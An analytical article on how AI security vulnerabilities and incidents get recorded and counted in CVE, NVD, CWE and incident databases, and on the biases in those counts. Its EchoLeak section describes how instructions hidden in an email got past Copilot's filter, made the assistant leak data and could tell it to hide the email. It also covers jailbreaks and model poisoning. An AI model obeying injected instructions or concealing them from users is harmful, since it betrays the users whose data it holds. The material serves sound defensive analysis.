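# Tracking AI security incidents and vulnerabilities over time: what the records capture and what they miss

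## How security flaws and attacks become public records

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on artificial intelligence systems and with the use of such systems by attackers and defenders. Public knowledge of it comes from databases of software flaws, research papers, company reports of attacks they have noticed, and collections of press stories. An entry exists in these records only because someone found a problem, told others and wrote it down under a particular set of rules. Journalists, vendors and governments count the entries and read the totals as a trend, but the totals can rise or fall because people find, report or record more or fewer problems, even when the danger stays the same.

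A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. Most public counts follow the definition of the CVE Program, which runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, an international list that gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a description. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data are changed) or availability (a service stops). An exploit is the code or method that uses a vulnerability.

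A security incident is an event in which someone attacked a system or its security failed. The definition in NIST's *security incident*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is wider and takes in events that only potentially endanger a system, so a count based on it would include near misses. Vulnerabilities and incidents come apart in both directions. Many flaws never figure in a known attack, and a clerk who reads out a password to a stranger on the telephone causes an incident without any fault in the software. (Even here the definitions differ: for NIST, a weakness in an office's procedures is a vulnerability too, while the CVE Program lists only weaknesses in products.)

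The phrase "AI security" covers three things that have little to do with one another:

- Flaws in AI systems. An email assistant reads an incoming message, follows an instruction hidden in it and forwards private files to the sender. This is prompt injection: an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.
- Attacks carried out with AI. Criminals use a language model to write phishing messages that imitate a company's official mail, a practice described by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.
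- Flaws in any software that AI helped to find. A researcher's AI tool turns up a memory error in an old image library. The library itself contains no AI.

A vulnerability database may include both the email assistant's flaw and the image library's flaw, but it will not include the phishing campaign because phishing does not require a software flaw.

### One flaw and its dates

In a hypothetical case, a small open-source project maintains a library that lets chat assistants open attached documents. In March 2023, a volunteer adds a feature that doesn't check file names properly, so a specially crafted document can expose other files on the same server. Nobody notices for more than two years. A dozen more events in the flaw's history then follow, each with its own date.

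Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined how many of those dates the public can find. They took 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and searched machine-readable records for the date of each event. The right-hand column shows their results.

| Event | Date in the invented case | Exploited flaws with a public date |
|---|---|---|
| A developer introduces the flaw | March 2023 | none |
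| A researcher discovers it | 4 November 2025 | 9.6% |
| The researcher reports it privately | 10 November 2025 | 0% |
| A numbering authority reserves a CVE number | 12 December 2025 | not measured |
| The developers write a fix | 18 December 2025 | not measured |
| They release the fixed version | 8 January 2026 | 15.7% |
| The flaw becomes public | 20 January 2026 | 98.1% |
| The CVE record appears | 21 January 2026 | counted with disclosure |
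| Someone posts exploit code | 28 January 2026 | 36.4% |
| Attackers first use the flaw | 2 February 2026 | 99.9% |
| CISA lists it as exploited | 18 February 2026 | counted with first use |
| The NVD enriches the record | 19 February 2026 | not measured |
| A newspaper covers it | 20 February 2026 | not measured |

The date a flaw was introduced is always missing because CVE records list affected versions without dates. Discovery dates are almost as rare, and those that exist are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 362. All but one came from the software distributor Red Hat and record the day Red Hat learned of the flaw, and 192 of them fall after public disclosure. None of the 3,758 flaws had a public date for the private report, which is needed to judge how quickly a vendor responded.

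Developers often fix a flaw without drawing attention to it. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 flaws in Maven, an ecosystem of Java libraries, and classed 43% of the fixes as silent, meaning that the code change carried no public information about a vulnerability. They could establish every date for 593 flaws. In 487 cases, the fixed version came out before the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), as in the invented case. In the other 106, it came out afterwards, including 40 in which the fix was written only after the NVD entry appeared.

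*Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, points out that a company that both builds and runs its software can fix a flaw without the public ever hearing of it. Many AI assistants are hosted services run by the company that built them. Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires action from someone other than the supplier. It can choose whether to disclose other flaws.

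CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that may assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. Many are software suppliers that number flaws in their own products, while others are research groups, national response teams and bug bounty firms. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal. If it declines, or does not respond within 72 hours of a flaw becoming public, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to act. A CNA may not refuse a number solely because the technology is AI. The year in a CVE number can be the year of disclosure, publication or reservation, so sorting flaws by that year does not reliably show when they arose or became public. For example, the library's flaw dates from 2023 and became public in 2026, but its number may begin with CVE-2025.

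A reserved number has no details attached until the CNA publishes the record, which it must do within 72 hours of disclosing the number. Sometimes an outside advisory mentions the number first, which NVD's *CVE FAQs* call "Reserved but Public". The finished record must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the weakness (or state that it is still unknown) and link to a public source. Its description must not credit people or tools. Credit belongs in an optional field, so a CNA can follow every rule without recording that an AI system found the flaw, which makes AI-discovered vulnerabilities harder to count.

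The NVD, a US government database, normally shows a new record within an hour. Its staff may then enrich the record by adding a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), such as "buffer overflow", and a machine-readable list of affected products. The NVD now intends to enrich only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in federal or critical software. It marks the rest "Not Scheduled" under *Vulnerability Status*. In the invented case, the record keeps that label for four weeks. The NVD then enriches it within a business day because CISA has listed the flaw.

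CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps the best-known catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which it set up under *BOD 22-01*, a directive on federal information systems. According to SecurityWeek, each entry must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Some entries have no public report of an attack behind them, so outsiders must rely on CISA's judgment. The security company VulnCheck keeps a catalogue with looser entry conditions. Its *Coverage Criteria* admit any flaw that someone has publicly reported as exploited or that the company's own sensors have detected, with or without a patch or a CVE number.

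The date a catalogue lists a flaw is a poor estimate of the date of the first attack, though analysts often use it as one. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 2,401 were catalogue listing dates and 875 were first detections by decoy servers and similar sensors. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021 because its catalogue opened that day. Shadowserver, a group that runs decoy servers, had 324 flaws listed on a single day in 2023, when someone imported its history. Such backfill, the later addition of older events to a database, looks like a wave of attacks on a chart.

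### Records outside the CVE catalogue

The CVE catalogue held about 418,000 records in November 2026, but much of what matters for AI is never recorded there. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, publishes security advisories with their own identifiers, and some of these have no CVE number. Academics describe attacks they have tried in a laboratory, whether or not any vendor agrees that a flaw exists. Companies that run AI models publish threat reports on the misuse they have seen. The phishing campaign described earlier would most likely appear in one of those reports, if the company noticed it and chose to write about it.

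AI vulnerability databases use their own definitions. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the public site of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), whose categories include ethics and performance as well as security. One AVID report describes a model whose mood rating for a neutral sentence about where a film was shot changes with the country named. That is a real defect, but without a security impact it should not get a CVE number.

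The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms that involve an AI system. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports, which its editors had grouped into 1,366 incidents. In one, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, which is not a security incident in any ordinary sense. MITRE, which maintains the CVE Program, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A new entry in ATLAS may only be a more careful description of an old technique.

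### From flaws to counts

A simple identity links the number of records to the number of flaws:

recorded flaws = existing flaws × share found × share disclosed × share recorded

Suppose a body of software contains 10,000 flaws. Researchers find 10% of them (1,000) and disclose half of those (500), and the database records 80% of the disclosed flaws (400). If better tools raise the share found to 25% and nothing else changes, researchers find 2,500 flaws and disclose 1,250, and the database records 1,000. The database now records 2.5 times as many flaws, though the software is no worse, and is safer if its developers fix the disclosed flaws.

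The total alone is not enough to tell which factor changed. Software with 25,000 flaws and the original shares would also yield 1,000 records, and that would be bad news. The total can also stay flat while the factors change. If the share of flaws found rose to 25% but an overloaded database recorded only 32% of disclosures, the total would again be 400, even though researchers had found two and a half times as many flaws.

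There is some evidence for that last possibility. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Some participants said the number of reports they received had risen tenfold or more, with many duplicates and false alarms, and described backlogs in publishing CVE records. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security told the forum that finding more flaws does not translate directly into more CVE records, because people must still review and validate each finding. These are the impressions of people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated their own survey as a trial run. Still, they suggest that the four factors are not independent, because raising the share of flaws found can lower the share recorded.

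A CNA's policy also affects its share of the records. According to the Linux kernel documentation, kernel changes that are "potentially security issues" automatically receive CVE numbers as part of the normal release process. A CNA that required proof of harm would produce fewer records for the same code. At the CVE forum, Jerry Gamblin, also of Empirical Security, attributed part of the catalogue's growth to the rising number of CNAs, which document issues that might once have gone unrecorded.

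The identity has two limits when used to study trends. First, existing flaws have built up over years, while an annual count includes only those that reached the database in one year. The invented library's flaw adds one to the total for 2026 but doesn't show how carefully anyone wrote code that year. Second, the newest flaws have had the least time to become known. Statisticians call the resulting undercount of recent events right-censoring, and it can make the end of a chart dip when nothing has improved.

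The same calculation works for attacks, with "share noticed" in place of "share found". The result is more uncertain, because attackers have good reason to avoid being noticed, while researchers who find flaws usually want credit.

### Four biases in vulnerability statistics

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), written long before AI tools were involved, follows a flaw from a researcher's choice of target to its entry in a database and names four biases introduced along the way. Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin, who represented the Open Security Foundation and its Open Sourced Vulnerability Database, both maintained vulnerability databases and were frustrated by how people used their data.

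Selection bias comes from what people choose to study. Researchers pick certain software and look for certain errors, and a database's staff monitor certain sources and miss the rest, including many advisories in languages they do not read. In August 2008, a single researcher using simple methods caused a marked spike in reported flaws involving symbolic links, which are file-system shortcuts. The spike reflected that researcher's work rather than a sudden increase in programmers' mistakes. In the identity, selection bias affects the share found and, through the choice of sources, the share recorded.

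Publication bias affects how much security research becomes public. A researcher may publish everything, only a hint or nothing, and a database may see a disclosure and decline to list it. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher of industrial control systems who stopped publishing flaws and kept them private to give a new business a competitive advantage. This would lower the number of recorded flaws in such systems without making them any less open to attack.

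They coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in what counts as one vulnerability. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives each flaw its own. They considered abstraction bias the most common source of trouble for analysts. A well-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that affected the products of more than 100 vendors. *BHUSA15* (2015), a blogger's notes on a conference talk by Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns, records that the firm Secunia counted Heartbleed as 210 vulnerabilities, the two speakers as one, and some of the audience as three. Today's CVE rules would count it as one, because products that are vulnerable through the same shared code get one number. But the rules bind only CNAs, and even CNAs' counts depend heavily on judging whether developers could fix two problems independently.

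If thirty chat assistants include the same vulnerable document library, the CVE Program should count one flaw, but it may count thirty if the same prompt injection works on all of them and they share no vulnerable code.

Measurement bias covers errors in analysing, verifying and cataloguing a flaw. A researcher may report something that is not a vulnerability, a vendor may play down the severity, and a database analyst may miss an affected version. Christey and Martin observed that vague reports tend to receive the worst possible severity score because nobody can rule out the worst case. AI may be adding to this problem. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the 2026 CVE forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score without working through the criteria.

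A single mistake of this kind can change how many flaws appear to have been exploited before disclosure. In the first version of their measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had exploitation dates for 5,620 flaws. They then found that 2,225 of those dates, or 40%, came from a tool that had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. After they corrected the entries, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" dropped from 458 to 86.

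## EchoLeak: a prompt injection flaw that received a CVE number

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. An outsider could steal a company's internal data by sending an email to one of its employees, who did not have to open it. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the number CVE-2025-32711.

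Copilot answers a question by fetching related material from the user's mailbox, files and chats and passing it to a language model with the question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers exploited this with an email to an employee. The email contained instructions for the model, worded as if for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the employee later asked Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover, such as staff leave, Copilot fetched the email together with genuine documents. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive information and put it into an answer that made the employee's browser send it to the attacker. Sending the information also relied on gaps in Microsoft's ordinary controls on links and web content. Anything given to the model could leak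 this way, including earlier chats, emails and company documents.

The finders called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim did not have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Copilot read the email while scanning the mailbox in the background. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* instead reported that nothing happened until the user asked a related question, which fits Ravia's account better. In a blog post with the same title as the finders' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

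Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January. According to Goldman, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim held back its research until Microsoft had dealt with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final fix to May. Aim and Microsoft both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very slow, though he seems to have counted to publication rather than to the fix. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Ravia's report is now on the website of Cato Networks, which has absorbed Aim's research team, and is dated 31 May 2025. A program that collected dates from web pages would wrongly place Aim's publication 11 days before Microsoft's.

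Microsoft told Goldman that Aim had reported the flaw before it affected any customers. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations open to attack, but that there was no evidence of anyone targeting them. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the malicious email could instruct Copilot not to mention it in answers, leaving a victim little reason to suspect anything. The assurance probably rests on what Microsoft could see in its own systems. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, is subtitled "The First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit in a Production LLM System". A count of attacks based on titles might include it, although the exploit was a demonstration by Aim's researchers.

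### What the CVE record contains

The CVE record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) republishes, has a one-sentence description that refers to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" and the disclosure of information over a network. It lists Microsoft as both the supplier and the numbering authority. Its severity codes indicate that the attacker needs no account and the victim does not have to do anything. The record does not name the finder, explain how the attack worked, or give dates for the discovery, private report or fix. Microsoft linked only to its own advisory, and the CVE Program added the link to Aim's report.

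"Command injection" is Microsoft's own term. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which dates from August 2023, sets out three groups of AI flaws:

- Inference manipulation changes a model's response to a single request. It includes command injection and "input perturbation", in which small changes to valid input consistently produce wrong output.
- Model manipulation means tampering with a model during training, either directly or through its training data.
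- Inferential information disclosure means working out secrets from a model's responses, such as its hidden instructions or whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

Microsoft avoids the term "prompt injection" because adding text to a prompt is harmless unless it substantially changes what the model does, and because an attacker can also hide a command in an image. As a result, anyone who searches CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" will miss EchoLeak.

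The CVE record has only a dash in the field for affected versions. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the flaw there, so customers had no old version to look for and no update to install. The record has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to mark this. Because it lists no versions, the record also doesn't show how long the service was vulnerable.

Statistics built on CVE records often don't distinguish hosted services from installed software. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that Microsoft added EchoLeak to its monthly list of security fixes for June 2025, bringing the total to 68. Because Copilot is a hosted service, that total slightly overstates the work administrators faced that month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next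 30 days. In November 2026, about a year and a half after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the system still gave it a score of about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the NVD scored it at 7.5 ("high"). Both judged that the attack was easy and the loss of confidentiality serious. Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, but the NVD did neither. A chart of critical AI flaws would therefore include EchoLeak only if it used Microsoft's score. The number of flaws is also a matter of judgment. Ravia counts three in the main attack, but Microsoft published one record.

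Two other records for prompt injection flaws contain more detail. One, reproduced in Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in threads called issues. The flaw let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The other record describes a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming service from Amazon, that could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's workspace if the AI agent repeated malicious content.

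| | EchoLeak | GitLab | Kiro Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2026-136267 |
| Affected | "-" | Versions from 16.0, up to fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | The service from 18 May to 30 October 2026 |
| Action for users | None, according to Microsoft's advisory | Upgrade | None |
| Finder | Not named | joaxcar, through a bug bounty programme | Not named |
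| Supplier's score (CVSS 3.1) | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Weakness class | CWE-74 | CWE-1427 | CWE-78 and CWE-1427 |
| Number reserved | 9 April 2025 | 4 April 2024 | 24 November 2026 |
| Record published | 11 June 2025 | 13 February 2025 | 25 November 2026 |

An administrator can compare the GitLab record with the version on the company's server and know what to do. Nobody can do that with a hosted service, but Amazon gave dates in the Kiro Web record, so a subscriber can at least work out whether to look for signs of an attack. Microsoft could have done the same for EchoLeak. However, the Kiro Web record lacks the hosted-service tag, so a search for that tag would find EchoLeak and miss Kiro Web.

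Because customers didn't need to take any action, the CVE rules would have let Microsoft fix EchoLeak without disclosing it if the company had judged that the flaw could not cause significant harm.

### The dispute over CVE numbers for models

EchoLeak easily fits the CVE rules' definition of a vulnerability, a weakness in a product that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Copilot is a product, and an outsider could use the flaw to read confidential data.

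It is harder to say whether a jailbreak fits. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden. If a user persuades a chatbot to write insults, the developer's policy has failed, but no secrets have leaked, no data have changed and the service still runs. One could argue that the integrity of the model's behaviour has suffered, but then almost any wrong answer that a user can provoke would be a vulnerability. Microsoft's classification turns on who is affected. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the report is out of scope, and severity rises if the response reaches other users or influences decisions about them. (Other companies set the boundary elsewhere.)

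An attacker can poison a model's training data by adding examples that, for instance, make an image classifier mislabel any picture with a hidden mark. A model sabotaged this way seems to fit the definition fairly well, because a particular file has a defect that an attacker can trigger, and users can replace the file. Yet in July 2023 the minutes of the CVE Board (2023), which oversees the CVE Program, listed "a model training issue" as an example of something that is not a vulnerability. The remark doesn't distinguish careless training from sabotage. Microsoft does count poisoning as a vulnerability if it has a demonstrable effect on the finished model.

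NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. A model is a file of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. A framework loads the file, and an application controls who can query the model and what happens to its answers. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone enters database commands into an input such as a website's search box. The database runs them as designed, and the flaw is in the website, which passed them on.

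NVIDIA asks two questions about any proposed number for a model. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that a number would help users find and fix it? It answers "no" to both for most known attacks:

- If attackers copy a model by sending it many queries, the service should have restricted access or given less detailed answers.
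- If they recover training data from the answers, the operator should monitor queries or add privacy protections.
- If a model file runs malicious code when someone loads it, the fault lies in the file format or the framework. A safer format removes the risk.
- If a prompt jailbreaks the model, the application failed to detect or limit it. Every model is open to such prompts, so a number would add nothing.

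NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models, though it thinks that checking where data and models came from is often the better remedy.

The database comparison is imperfect because a website's developer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. Gruss told Goldman that this mixing of trusted and untrusted text is the basic design flaw behind EchoLeak, and that a lasting solution might have to come from the models themselves. If he is right, NVIDIA is assigning responsibility for the flaw to developers who can reduce it but not remove it. Even so, a CVE number for the model would not be much more useful, because users who looked it up would find no safe version to switch to.

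The Kiro Web record is a compromise of sorts. The CVE number is assigned to Amazon's application, as NVIDIA would want, but according to the description, the attack may work in combination with specific models, including five listed as examples.

The security company Zafran, by contrast, argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of common identifiers slows the path from discovery to fix. If each researcher describes the same way of poisoning data differently, defenders have trouble writing detection rules, coordinating with other organisations and setting deadlines for repairs. Zafran does not measure the delay, but identifiers are fragmented. Mend's *Risks in AI models*, documentation for a commercial scanner, notes that CVE numbers exist for the libraries and frameworks used to build and run models, and describes the company's own identifiers for problems that have none. A customer of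 two such scanners could see one problem under two names and have no easy way to match them.

NVIDIA objects specifically to CVE numbers, so both sides could accept a separate catalogue for model flaws. The catalogue would need rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same flaw. This is difficult because a small change of wording can produce a new prompt, and retraining can change which prompts work.

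The CVE Program set up an AI working group in August 2024 to settle such questions, but progress was slow. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) noted that the group's survey on when to assign CVE numbers had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on flaws in how model files are loaded. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. This is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions. The board asked for more precise guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

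### CWE-1427, the weakness class for prompt injection

Prompt injection has its own class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), CWE-1427, which should make such flaws easy to count. The CWE list defines the class as covering products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. It followed CWE-1426, which covers software that fails to check a model's output. Cisco, which helps lead a separate AI working group for the CWE list, says CWE-1426 was the first new AI class and dates it to July 2024.

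CWE-1427 is narrower than "prompt injection" as most people use the term. Under its guidance, jailbreaks and prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted may belong in another class. EchoLeak's instructions arrived in a stranger's email, so Microsoft had some grounds for choosing CWE-74, the general class for injection. Others have read the guidance differently. The Common Weakness Enumeration entry links to two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a platform for programming tools, that carry CWE-1427 even though their descriptions mention indirect prompt injection. Microsoft also used CWE-1427 in August 2026 for a flaw in its Edge browser for iOS.

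Few vulnerability records use the class CWE-1427. *CWE 1427*, a page in a small vulnerability database, listed seven in about May 2026. Copies of the CWE entry that link to the CVE list showed 19 in mid-October and 32 in early December, or roughly one in 13,000 of all CVE records. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 17 in about November. These counts come from different databases, so they are weak evidence of how fast the number is growing. They also leave out EchoLeak and any other prompt injection flaw filed under a different class.

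Some of the listed records have nothing to do with prompts. One of the 32 concerns IBM i, an operating system for business servers, which could load a user's code in place of a system library. One of vuln.today's 17 is a similar flaw in building-management software from Johnson Controls. Both descriptions match CWE-427, the class for programs that search for their files in unsafe places, so the CWE-1427 label is probably a typo.

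## Attacks published in research papers and the flaws companies accept

In March 2020, years before prompt injection had its own weakness class, two organisations used catalogues built for ordinary software to record flaws in machine-learning systems. MITRE gave a CVE number to a flaw in one company's email filter. CERT/CC published a note about a flaw in a whole class of neural networks and gave the flaw only an internal number, VU#425163.

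The email filter Proofpoint Email Protection wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical data that mail programs normally hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, use them to copy the filter's machine-learning model (a technique called model extraction), and study the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably.

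MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2019-20634*, was published on 30 March 2020 and links to slides from a 2019 conference. Its description names the product, but the fields for supplier, product and version contain "n/a". The description covers the product "through 2019-09-08", a date rather than a version number. NIST filed the flaw under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", so a search by weakness class would probably not connect it with other attacks on models.

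Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the flaw mattered. The company said the copied score was an intermediate one, not used directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time. It still listed all versions as affected. It offered changes to settings instead of a patch, such as rejecting mail to non-existent addresses so that no bounced message would return the scores to the sender. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 ("low"). INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, also has a score of 4.3 ("medium") under an older version of the scoring system.

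Unlike this record, which had gaps of its own, VU#425163 had no named product, no company that could respond and nothing for customers to do. It concerns classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a common method that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Under CERT/CC's definition of the flaw, if a model gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can find another input *x′* that differs from *x* by less than a small amount ε but gets a different label, *y′*. In one demonstration on a closed course in March 2019, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes.

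CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It did not notify or list any suppliers, because its note did not describe a particular product. The severity score on the page is 0 only because nobody filled in the fields.

### Why a class-wide weakness fits badly into the CVE catalogue

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if VU#425163 received a CVE number. Three of the four researchers had helped write that note. They checked the flaw against the CVE rules of the time and concluded that it seemed to qualify. There was a precedent, since MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files, has a CVE number for a weakness in its design.

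However, several of the researchers and their colleagues at CERT/CC thought the flaw belonged in a list of weakness types. Unlike MD5, gradient descent has no published standard or body responsible for it, so no supplier could confirm or repair the flaw. Whether an attacker can exploit it also depends on the product around the model, because some models never receive input from outsiders. Finally, many organisations have to promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE number, and this one had no fix.

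The researchers also tried to score the flaw's severity. Under the scoring rules, a score should reflect the "reasonable worst case", which is hard to limit for an algorithm that might be used in a photo album or a car. They assumed a car and arrived at 10.0, the maximum. A chart of severe AI flaws could therefore place VU#425163 at the top based on that score, or at the bottom based on the blank score on CERT/CC's page.

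The CVE rules seemed to require a single number for a vulnerable algorithm, however many products used it. If each vulnerable trained model had its own number instead, Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred new records a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers issued in 2019. Under either approach, administrators couldn't tell which systems were exposed, because security scanners look for known versions of products and companies rarely reveal how they trained their models.

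A CVE number for a flaw in a model can work when one company controls the model. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models.

### What a research paper documents

Most of what is known about attacks on models comes from research papers. By 2020, one widely followed list had more than 1,900 papers on inputs designed to fool models, all published since 2014. By then, CERT/CC had published one note on a flaw in a machine-learning algorithm.

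A research paper on an attack states which model the researchers attacked, what the attacker knew about it, what the attacker could change and how often the attack worked. For example, Spring and colleagues discuss a paper in which researchers printed a T-shirt pattern that hid the wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. The paper did not specify exactly which trained copies of the detectors they used. It is evidence that the attack is possible, but a shop with security cameras could not learn from it whether its own cameras were vulnerable, how to fix them, or whether any burglar had used the attack.

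A high success rate in a paper can also understate or overstate the danger, because the test conditions may be unlike those a real attacker faces. Many researchers allow only tiny changes to an input because this makes the mathematics manageable. Spring and colleagues object that this limit is artificial, since someone who can alter a file can usually alter all of it. But researchers also often give themselves access that an attacker would have to work for. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that published attacks tend to ignore this difficulty, as well as changes in lighting, noisy data and backup sensors.

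Laboratory attacks end up in collections of incidents. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed nine databases of AI incidents and found that five drew on research papers. Their own definition of an AI security incident includes attacks that testers carry out. Analysts can also mistake a prototype for a real attack, as when a security company took a university's experiment for criminal malware.

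Readers also can't tell from a paper's dates when a flaw arose or when attackers first used it. Researchers may try an attack months before they submit a paper about it, then post a preprint, revise it and present it at a conference. Spring and colleagues describe a custom in machine learning of publishing attacks without first warning developers, so a flaw sometimes becomes public on the day the preprint is posted. In other cases, the supplier has known about the flaw for months by then.

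*Mind the Gap* shows how misleading these dates can be. The preprint's number dates it to December 2024, but a later revision contains database counts from 25 June 2025. The publisher's template text, still at the top of that revision, gives the conference date as June 2018.

The same problem affects *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), a study of which flaws AI companies accept. The researchers examined company policies up to August 2025, posted their paper on 7 September and revised it on 21 January 2026. The conference that accepted it took place on 12–14 August 2026, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers*, so dating the findings by the conference would make them seem a year newer than they are.

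### Which flaws AI companies accept

Another version of the study, titled *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, describes the method. The researchers took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and grouped the entries by company, which gave them 264 companies. For each company, they looked for a way to report vulnerabilities on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found none for 96 companies (36%). About 40% of companies paid for valid reports, 16% had a formal programme without payment, and 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact.

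That left 168 policy documents, of which 48 mentioned AI. The study's figure that 18% of companies address AI security comes from this count. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 short units, each with one idea, and coded them. To test the codes, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One researcher then coded the rest.

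The table gives the acceptance rates for the main types of flaw. The denominators count only policies that explicitly accept or exclude the type.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
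| Inference attacks (working out facts about training data) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misquote. The ten companies that explicitly accept prompt injection are 71% of those that take a position, but less than 4% of the sample. If one more of the seven companies accepted hallucinations, the rate would double. Elsewhere, the paper gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, which do not match its own counts.

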